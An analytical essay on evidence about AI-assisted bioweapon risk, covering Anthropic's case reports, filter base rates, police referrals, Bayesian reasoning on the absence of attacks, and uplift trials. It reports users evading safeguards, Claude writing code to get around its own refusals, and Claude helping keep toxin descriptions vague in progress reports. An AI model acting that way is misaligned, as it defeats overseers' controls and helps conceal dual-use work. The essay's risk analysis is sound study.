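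In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project was at an early stage, but the data suggested that the group probably had the virus in its laboratory. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to older ones, which Anthropic judges gave mainly clerical help.

The orthopoxvirus case is less reassuring. A customer of a reseller used Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experiments, doses and statistics. The filter did not stop this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences.

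In both toxin cases, the filter let most of the work through by design. Anthropic built it to stop novices from recreating known mass-casualty weapons, but these scientists were studying new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons.

None of the five cases measures uplift. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but the application in this case described access to a high-containment laboratory, and a group with that access could presumably have written it without AI. The cases are therefore much better evidence that Claude sped up dual-use research than that it enabled the scientists to do anything they could not otherwise have done.

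Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic does not say how many. The search gives some idea of how common such work is among these institutions, but it does not show how many private individuals are seeking weapons.

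### How reviewers and critics read the cases

Anthropic concludes from the cases that significant dual-use research is going on at institutions linked to states of concern, and that the researchers routinely get around its controls to use Claude. It does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. Jacob Klein, who heads its threat intelligence team, told the New York Times about the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

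Two outside experts who reviewed the findings before publication went further. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings were real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. Both experts assume an intent that Anthropic says it could not establish. Weber's reading rests partly on his view that Russia, China and North Korea have active weapons programmes. If a country has such a programme, virus research at its military institutes is more likely to be part of it. But Anthropic did not name the countries, so readers cannot apply that reasoning to particular cases.

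Other specialists were less alarmed. Wain-Hobson collects several of their comments in *Anthropic Park 2*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to determine how, if at all, the research was related to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to see the scientists' publications, their institutions' affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. The biologist Kristian Andersen called the work "just basic research". Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, thought scientists could have achieved everything in the cases without AI, but that AI put the methods within reach of more people. t3n's *KI als Bedrohung?* (2026) also reports that some in the field considered the warning exaggerated.

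Wain-Hobson, a virologist, replies that the users hid their identities and got around safeguards, which conscientious researchers would not do. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic does not serve these countries and even a cancer researcher there would have to hide their location to use Claude. Since most of the work in the 30-day search was ordinary science, evading the controls seems to be common among harmless users too. The scientist in the second toxin case also told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. That is harder to explain, though researchers sometimes have innocent reasons for secrecy, such as protecting unpublished results.

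### Why capable attackers are hard to recognise

Dual use makes intent hard to judge from a conversation, because a vaccine developer and a weapon maker can ask in the same words how a virus escapes the immune system. Even researchers who answer honestly may be wrong about the purpose of their work, as some were at the Soviet organisation Biopreparat.

Anthropic argues that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated. Someone who announces a wish to kill either doesn't know that companies look for dangerous requests or doesn't care, while someone more careful can split the work into questions that look like legitimate research. A filter that relies on stated intent will therefore tend to catch less capable people and miss those best able to do harm. Such a filter is still worth having, since even an unskilled person can poison a family, but the number of openly malicious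 users is a poor guide to the risk of a deliberate epidemic.

The known cases fit this pattern. The ricin user spoke of killing but showed no sign of being able to make the poison, while the scientists in Anthropic's cases had skills and laboratories but expressed no wish to hurt anyone. Neither company is publicly known to have found a user with both the intent and the ability.

### Looking for 100 people among 1.2 billion

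Even an excellent filter would mostly flag innocent people, because serious attackers are so rare. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose 100 of them are seriously seeking help with a biological attack, and a filter flags 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That is probably better than any real filter could do, yet it would flag about 1.2 million innocent people along with 99 of the 100 seeking help with an attack.

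The filter then catches 99 of the 100 serious seekers. It also flags 0.1% of the 1.2 billion people who are not planning anything, which is about 1.2 million people. A flagged account picked at random has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of belonging to a serious seeker.

The same result follows from the base rate, which is 1 serious seeker in 12 million users. The filter flags 99% of serious seekers and 0.1% of everyone else, so a flag is 990 times as likely for a serious seeker. Statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*, meaning how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Dividing 12 million by 990 gives about 12,000, so although the flag is strong evidence, the base rate is so low that only about 1 in 12,000 flagged users is a serious seeker.

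Suppose trained staff then review every flagged account, and keep the flag on 99% of the serious seekers and 1% of the others. That leaves 98 serious seekers among about 12,000 innocent people, or about 1 in 120.

| Stage | Serious seekers | Other users | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| After the filter | 99 | 1.2 million | 1 in 12,000 |
| After a second review | 98 | 12,000 | 1 in 120 |
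| After a third review as good as the second | 97 | 120 | nearly 1 in 2 |

The third review would probably help less than calculated, because the calculation assumes that each review makes its mistakes independently, and the reviewers are all reading the same conversation. If the filter flagged a student's thriller plot and the second reviewer agreed, the third may well agree too. At ten minutes an account, reading the 1.2 million accounts flagged by the filter would also take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people.

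The result depends heavily on the invented number of serious seekers. If there were 10,000, nearly half of the accounts left after the second review would be genuine, compared with about 1 in 1,200 if there were only 10. The 99% detection rate is also generous, because capable attackers disguise their questions. If the filter caught only half of the serious seekers, 1 flagged account in 24,000 would be genuine.

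The Journal reported "hundreds" of users, far fewer than the 12,000 left in the example, so OpenAI's reviewers may be stricter or may be counting a narrower set of questions. But OpenAI has not published the error rates of its process, so nobody outside the company can say how many of those users, if any, were dangerous.

### When to call the police

If the company in the example sent every account that passed the second review to the police, officers would receive about 12,000 names, and fewer than 100 would belong to serious seekers. Being reported could seriously harm the others. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises another Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI worried that unannounced police visits would distress young people and their families.

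But a user who passed both reviews would still be about 100,000 times as likely as the average user to be a serious seeker. That is a good reason to close the account or investigate it, since a mistaken ban does much less harm than a mistaken police visit. Bans do harm too, especially if filters are broad. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model would block questions about personal health problems and undergraduate coursework.

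The police can also help identify which flagged users are serious, because they have information that the company lacks. If they check their records and find something, such as an earlier threat or a suspicious purchase, that is 100 times as common among serious seekers as among other flagged users, the chance that the user is a serious seeker rises from 1 in 120 to nearly 1 in 2. Referring a doubtful account could therefore be worthwhile if officers check their records before they visit anyone.

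A case of threatened gun violence shows how hard it is to decide whether to report a user. Mint describes a teenager in Texas who spent hours using ChatGPT to role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and as far as its employees know, he has not hurt anyone.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automatic system flagged another user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, for describing gun violence. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that human reviewers examined the account and the company banned it, but that it did not see the credible and imminent planning that would have justified a referral. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), the local police already knew of other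 worrying behaviour, outside information that could have changed the assessment of the risk. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports the discovery of a second account, so the ban had not kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT.

After the shooting, OpenAI promised to report credible threats even if the user named no target or time. It had previously made roughly 15 to 30 law enforcement referrals a year, according to Mint, but it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, but if Mint's figures are right, the yearly rate has risen about 30 to 50 times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI also gave no breakdown, so the public does not know how many referrals concerned biology or how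 many of the users turned out to be dangerous.

A large number of cases doesn't by itself stop a company from reporting them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. But US law requires companies to report sexual images of children, and possessing one is a crime. Asking about ricin usually isn't a crime, so the reviewer has to guess what the person intends to do.

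### What no company sees

The people with the strongest reasons to hide are the most likely to be missing from company records. They can run a downloaded model at home, and Pearl notes that such models can be modified to no longer refuse. Safeguards and account bans at OpenAI or Anthropic do not affect anyone using a downloaded model, and they may give more people a reason to use one.

A company may have nothing to review even on its own systems, because some services keep no record of conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case used one of these services. A filter can still block a dangerous question as it arrives, but investigators cannot read earlier questions.

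Resellers also hide individual users from the AI company, which sees one account for many people. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Those customers didn't know they were using Claude, and Anthropic had no direct relationship with them.

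A user can also spread a project over several providers, so that each sees only a harmless-looking part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that hostile users increasingly seemed to be doing this, though its examples involve propaganda and online crime. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher working on electronic warfare ran a private model alongside Claude. Anthropic says it shares what it finds with other companies, but companies can only share activity they have noticed.

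Finally, AI companies rarely see what users do offline. When a group in Yemen used Claude to develop guided rockets, Anthropic learned of an apparently failed test because the users came back within hours to ask what had gone wrong. If they had given up, or if the test had worked, the company might not have learned the result. If users stopped writing after a biological experiment, their silence would be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI describes a similar limit in its findings on some accounts it banned for surveillance work linked to China, which it calls a "limited snapshot" of how people use AI for that purpose.

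### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

Companies also choose which findings to publish, and they have reasons both to publicize alarming ones and to hold them back. Anthropic wants restrictions on advanced biological AI, and it uses the five cases to argue that only verified users should have access to the most capable systems. Two days after the report appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, as t3n notes. Alarming cases help to support these arguments, and they can also make a company's models look powerful and its safeguards look necessary. But strong claims about danger may bring regulation that hurts Anthropic too, which is one of the anonymous biologist's complaints.

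Some of the report's details are embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes them more believable. Anthropic admits that Claude wrote code to get around its own refusals, that a banned operator returned within days, and that a strong model drafted the orthopoxvirus application without interruption. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish and withheld the details outsiders would need to check its judgement.

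A company that keeps quiet avoids bad publicity and possible lawsuits. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, and such plaintiffs look for evidence that employees saw a warning. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first rated its GPT-5 model as high-risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating in autumn 2025, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That is a legitimate concern, but refusals also annoy paying customers. Privacy is also a legitimate reason for silence, since most people who ask strange questions have done nothing wrong.

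Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily. The public learned about the ChatGPT conversations only because people spoke to a newspaper. Another company could have similar records unknown to outsiders if it didn't want to publish them and nobody spoke to the press.

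## What the absence of an attack can and cannot show

Failing to find evidence of something counts against its existence only to the extent that we would expect to find evidence if it existed. Someone who searches a small flat and finds no dog has good evidence that there isn't one, while someone who glances at a forest from a passing train and sees no wolves has learned almost nothing. "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a popular reply to people who take comfort from the lack of attacks, is therefore false as a general rule. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the saying makes sense only if it means that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence of absence.

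Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For bioweapons, the matching questions are what share of attempts anyone would have noticed and how long AI has been good enough to help.

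### Bayes' rule and the missing catastrophe

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. It starts with the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence comes in and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and then observes something that is three times as likely if AI is harmless as if it is dangerous. The odds that AI is harmless rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

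When no events have been seen, the likelihood ratio depends on how many were expected under each hypothesis. If events happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is exp(−rT), where exp(x) means about 2.718 raised to the power x. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is therefore exp((higher rate − lower rate) × T).

In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, biology and biosecurity experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, so there have been roughly 1.5 years without such an epidemic to compare with the higher estimate.

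The rates differ by 0.012 a year, so 1.5 years without an attack gives a likelihood ratio of exp(0.012 × 1.5), or about 1.02, in favor of the lower rate. Someone who began with even odds should now give the lower rate a probability of 50.4%. Raising that probability to 95% would take a ratio of about 20, which would require about 250 years without an attack.

The absence of a catastrophe so far does little to distinguish between these two views, because it was very likely under both. The chance of 1.5 years without a catastrophe is 99.6% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 97.8% if it is 1.5%. Even with an annual risk of 50%, the chance would be 35%.

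One catastrophe would cancel the evidence from about 134 years without one, because a catastrophe is five times as probable at the higher rate.

### Where silence does count

Smaller events should be more common than catastrophes, so their absence can be more informative. As an invented example, suppose dangerous AI would lead to five serious precursors a year, such as failed batches of toxin made with an AI system's help, and harmless AI would lead to one. If every precursor became public, 1.5 years without one would favour harmless AI by a likelihood ratio of exp(4 × 1.5), or about 400, which would persuade nearly anyone.

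If only a tenth of precursors became public, the expected numbers would fall to 0.5 and 0.1 a year. The same 1.5 years without a public precursor would then give a likelihood ratio of exp(0.4 × 1.5), or about 1.8, which should barely change anyone's view.

| Visible share | Public cases expected in 1.5 years if AI is dangerous | Public cases expected if AI is harmless | Ratio favouring harmless AI if there are none |
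|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.5 | 1.5 | 400 |
| 1 in 2 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 20 |
| 1 in 4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The strength of the sceptic's argument therefore depends on what share of attempts is visible. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's people report that they haven't been burgled, burglary there is at least rare, but if only 10% report this and the rest report nothing, we learn much less. Many biological attempts leave no victims and lead to no complaints, so the visible share is more plausibly low than high.

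Nobody knows what share of precursors becomes public, and averaging over the possibilities gives the sceptic a ratio near the low end. Suppose it is equally likely that all precursors become public and that only a tenth do. The combined ratio is then about 2.3, much closer to the 1.8 for a tenth than to the 400 for full visibility. Silence would be very surprising if AI were dangerous and all precursors became public, so observing it mostly rules out that combination. AI might be harmless, or it might be dangerous while few precursors become public.

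The calculation also assumes that there have been no recorded precursors to an attack, which depends on what counts as a precursor. Alarming questions to chatbots are very weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because people would ask them even if it were harmless. The ricin case in Gujarat is a better candidate for a precursor, if the chatbot's help mattered.

Counting Gujarat as one case divides every ratio in the table by five, because any single case is five times as probable if AI is dangerous. The evidence would still favour harmless AI by about 80 to 1 if every precursor became public, but it would favour dangerous AI by nearly 3 to 1 if only a tenth did. It would favour neither if slightly more than a quarter became public. Two people who agree on every known fact could therefore draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about what share of precursors stays hidden.

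### The rule of three

A statistician can also ask how high the risk could be, given that nothing has happened. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can therefore rule out a rate above 1% at that level of confidence.

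The same reasoning applies to a period of time. If the true rate were 3/T attacks a year, the chance of T years without an attack would be exp(−3), or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be even smaller.

No terrorist or criminal is known to have started an epidemic with 100,000 deaths in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 3/25, or 12% a year, which is eight times the experts' higher figure and 40 times their lower one. For the 1.5 years since April 2025, the bound is two such epidemics a year, which nobody has predicted. It would take 200 quiet years to bring the bound down to 1.5%, and 1,000 to bring it down to 0.3%. (Accidents complicate the longer record, since the experts' figures include them and the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed.)

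Treating 12% as an estimate of the risk, or even as a safe number to plan with, would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes what happened when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. About 13,000 babies had taken the test before her, all with correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using a best estimate of the rate, based on what the three researchers already knew about the test, gave 5.3%. A doctor who cautiously assumed the higher false-alarm rate would have underestimated the chance that she was ill. An AI company that assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate would likewise underestimate the chance that a flagged user was a real threat.

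### Laplace's rule and the choice of record

Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability, whereas the rule of three gives a bound. If something has happened S times in T trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (S + 1)/(T + 2), which is 1/(T + 2) for an event that has never happened. Norton, a philosopher of science, recounts how the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. For a history of 5,000 years, or about 1.8 million days, the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 1.8 million that the sun fails to rise tomorrow.

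For an epidemic that no terrorist or criminal has yet caused, the result depends mostly on when the count begins.

| Start of the record | Quiet years | Upper bound from the rule of three | Laplace's estimate for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900, when Carus's catalogue of cases begins | 127 | 0.024 a year | 0.8% |
| The anthrax letters of 2001 | 25 | 0.12 a year | 3.7% |
| General use of chatbots, from the end of 2022 | 4 | 0.75 a year | 17% |
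| AI at the level of top virologists, April 2025 | 1.5 | 2 a year | 29% |

The same absence of epidemics gives an estimate of under 1% or of nearly 30%. The estimate even depends on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2 in 3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11 in 21. The paper proposes a rule that gives the same answer in any unit: after T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). After 1.5 years without an epidemic, this rule gives a 40% chance of one in the coming year, which is even higher than in the table.

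No serious forecaster believes that figure. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the error comes from the rule's starting point, which gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial. In 1950, soon after a second country had acquired nuclear weapons, the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war within the year. The essay proposes choosing a sensible starting probability and lowering it with each year without the event. It does this by adding a constant M to the denominator, so that the probability after N such years is 1/(N + M + 2).

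A year and a half without an attack lowers a starting risk estimate of 1.5% only to 1.47%, and 25 years would lower it to 1.1%. Even 25 years without an attack would lower a starting estimate of 0.3% only to 0.28%. The result depends almost entirely on the starting estimate, which has to be based on something other than the absence of attacks.

Forecasters usually get a starting figure from a *reference class*, a set of similar cases whose frequency they know. A sceptic can reasonably choose biological terrorism, which has been rare and mostly unsuccessful, while someone more worried can choose technologies that give many more people a destructive ability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines past bioterrorism cases with reference classes from other fields and expert opinion. It estimates a 0.15% yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small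 group causes an epidemic, rising to 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, so it includes the central estimate without such help.

### Old years and new technology

Most years in a long record without an attack provide no evidence about whether AI has changed the risk. Suppose one person believes that the risk has always been 0.3% a year, and another believes that it was 0.3% until April 2025 and has been 1.5% since. They make identical predictions about every year before April 2025, so those years contribute a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The whole 25-year record therefore gives the same ratio, 1.02, as the last 1.5 years alone.

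A steadily growing risk would also be hard to detect. Suppose the risk started at 0.3% a year and doubled every year. After five years without an attack, it would have reached nearly 10% a year, but the likelihood ratio in favour of an unchanging risk would be only about 1.13.

The old record is still useful. Winkler and colleagues discuss a dye used in medical scans that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye replaces it, and none of the first 167 patients reacts. By the rule of three alone, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, 12 times the old dye's. But if doctors have reason to think that the new dye resembles the old one, they can start from the old rate and use the 167 patients to adjust it. Winkler and colleagues used this method and got an upper bound of 0.11%.

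Much of the dispute about AI is over whether the past rate of biological attacks is still a good starting point for estimating future risk. Sceptics think it is, because the obstacles that kept attacks rare, such as a lack of laboratory skill and motive, are mostly still there. Their opponents think AI is weakening one of those obstacles. Counting years without an attack can't settle this, but studies of what people can do with AI can help.

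### Rare attacks cause most of the deaths

Even a perfect count of terrorist attacks would be a poor guide to the harm, because attacks vary so much in size. Most deadly attacks kill a few people, but a handful kill hundreds or thousands, a pattern statisticians call *heavy-tailed*.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001, with 2,749 deaths in their data, was nearly six times as deadly as the next largest. They removed it, fitted several curves to the remaining attacks, and estimated the probability of at least one attack of that size over the 40 years. The estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the curve. The remaining record was therefore compatible with an attack far larger than any it contained.

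The worst attack so far is therefore a weak guide to how bad a future attack could be. The five deaths from the anthrax letters do not show that a biological attack can kill only a few people. With a heavy tail, average harm can also be large even if long periods pass without an attack. Righetti estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill around 2.5 million people. In his scenario with AI coaching, this averages 14,000 deaths a year, but about 99 years in 100 would have none.

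Sceptics can use the same data to argue that the risk is lower. In one of Clauset and Woodard's curves, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. Extending that curve to 100,000 deaths gives a risk of roughly 0.006% a year, about a fiftieth of the experts' 0.3%. That extension goes far beyond any attack in the data, and most of those attacks involved bombs and guns, whose effects don't spread from person to person. The experts' figure also includes accidents and attacks by states. Still, the calculation shows that a heavy tail alone is not enough to produce a figure of 0.3%. The case for a higher figure has to rest on how contagious disease differs from other weapons. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size.

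Their estimates also depend on the reference class. Using only international attacks raises the estimated chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September to 48%, and modelling each type of weapon separately raises it to 56%. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians challenged the method when the paper appeared, questioning how to model extreme events and whether attacks are independent of one another. If attackers copy each other, attacks come in clusters, and a long period without attacks is weaker evidence of what will follow the first success.

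### When prevention works

The better a safeguard works, the less evidence remains that anyone needed it. This is often called the prevention paradox.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median risk estimate was 1.25% a year, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A dangerous technology with good protection would carry nearly the same risk as the 0.3% baseline. It would take about 3,000 years without an attack to favor 0.3% over 0.4% by a likelihood ratio of 20.

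A company can't cite the absence of attacks as proof that its safeguards work. Records of past attacks have the same limitation. Clauset and Woodard point out that their data contain only attacks that happened, so their estimates already reflect prevention by police and intelligence services. A government that removed those protections could no longer rely on those estimates.

Comparing people who use AI with and without safeguards is more useful than waiting to see whether an attack happens. If safeguards keep attempts down, precursors to an attack should be more common where safeguards are missing, for example among people who use downloaded models or unprotected design tools, but companies can't see those users.

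### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Some philosophers see a further problem with learning from survival. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so every surviving civilisation finds a history without one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of extinction. ("Anthropic" here means "to do with observers" and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

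Suppose a type of disaster has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of every 100 possible histories, 50 have no disaster and 5 have a disaster that humanity survives. In the other 45, nobody survives. Among the 55 histories with survivors, only 5, or about 9%, include the disaster. Survivors who used that frequency to estimate the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

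The distortion disappears as the chance of survival approaches 100%. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive to remember it. Observation selection is therefore negligible for the disasters in the experts' forecasts.

The anthropic shadow is controversial even for extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that it biases estimates based on the historical record. In the comments on Rose's (2024) forum post about the paper, one commenter compared extinction to rain. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a yearly extinction risk of 50% and a risk of zero. After one year of survival, the probability of the 50% risk should fall to one third, just as it would for a yearly chance of rain after a dry year. A past frequency of zero does understate the risk, but it does so for any rare event that hasn't happened yet. Another commenter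 replied that a small effect could survive under some ways of reasoning about one's place among all observers, though he found those ways unreasonable. If Thomas is right, survival is ordinary evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to it as it does to any other event that hasn't happened.

### What would count against the danger

Sceptics can fairly object that a claim is untestable if no observation could weaken it. People who believe AI is dangerous are making such a claim if they treat a discovered attempt as evidence of the danger and years without one as evidence that attempts are hidden.

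If discovering an attempt would raise the probability that AI is dangerous, then by Bayes' rule failing to discover one must lower it, if only slightly. The quiet since April 2025 is therefore some evidence against the danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.02 for the absence of catastrophes and possibly much higher for the absence of precursors.

But a claim that is hard to test by waiting may be easy to test in other ways. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak before and after they learned the result of the trial with 153 novices, in which chatbots made no significant difference. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Under the amended version of Laplace's rule, the same drop would take about 167 years without such an outbreak, whereas the trial lasted eight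 weeks. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so the trial may not explain the whole drop.

An absence of reported precursors could also be strong evidence against the danger, if people first measured what share of precursors become public. Officials could, for instance, place harmless but suspicious-looking test orders with suppliers and count how many are reported. In the example comparing five precursors a year with one, silence favors the lower rate by a ratio of 20 after 1.5 years if half of the precursors become public, after 7.5 years if a tenth do, and after 15 years if 1 in 20 do. This would hold only if capable models were in wide use during those years, and if either safeguards were not the main reason for the silence or companies published reliable counts of what they had stopped. Repeated trials in which newer models still gave novices no significant help would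 strengthen the case.

Both sides would have to state their numbers in advance. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous should say how many precursors they expect the public to see by a given date, and lower their estimate if none appear. Someone who expects one a year should say how many it would take to change their mind. If every precursor became public, seeing three in a year would be only about twice as probable at a rate of five a year as at a rate of one, while seeing five would be 57 times as probable.

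## Trials and forecasts used in place of attack data

Before any attack happens, researchers can run trials that directly measure whether AI makes people better at the work an attacker would have to do. These trials produce real data about a small part of the problem. Forecasters can then estimate what the results mean for the chance of an epidemic, which takes in the whole problem, but their estimates are mostly judgement.

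### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI systems and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and judges decide who succeeded without knowing which group each volunteer was in.

These trials assign volunteers to groups at random, because the most motivated might otherwise all choose the chatbot, and their motivation would look like an effect of AI. A control group uses web search without the chatbot, because a chatbot's answer can look alarming and still add nothing to what a search would find. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a substitute task, such as writing an attack plan for experts to grade or making a harmless virus by similar methods.

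In an early study, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest published at RAND in 2024, teams planned a biological attack, some with one of two chatbots and others with only the internet. The plans did not differ significantly in quality. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly below the teams with only the internet, and teams with the other scored slightly above them. The chatbots were public versions that often refused to help, and AI has improved so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest. The study also covered only planning, which is probably one of the easier steps for an attacker.

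### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence so far on practical work comes from Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked there for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) Earlier hands-on studies involved ten people or fewer.

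Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before the random assignment, so that inexperience would not hide the models' effect.

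Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but received instruction only in safety. They were given goals without methods, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The trial had five tasks, and the main measure of success was whether a participant completed the three core ones: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy.

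Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The *risk ratio*, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79. A ratio below 1 means the chatbot group did worse, but a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. At the lower end, chatbots would cut a beginner's chance of success by three quarters, and at the upper end they would raise it from 6.6% to about 17%. The result counts against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but does not show that chatbots are useless to beginners.

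The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Three more successes in the chatbot group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.4. With five successes among internet users, the chatbot group would have needed 13 for the researchers' statistical test to show a significant benefit. The test would probably not have detected a doubling of the success rate, although such an increase would matter a great deal if many people were trying to make a virus.

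Other measures in the same trial were more favourable to the chatbots. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of chatbot users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The chatbot users also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of chatbot users got that far, though this is weaker evidence than it appears because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after the main results were in, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered test. Together, these results suggest that mid-2025 chatbots helped beginners a little, mostly in the early stages.

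### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The result's implications for the future depend on why the chatbot users failed. Better chatbots might help a lot if the users failed because they were given wrong answers, but might not help much if they lacked the manual skill that comes only with practice.

Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with chatbots asked for laboratory materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the chatbot users' opinion of their chatbots fell over the weeks.

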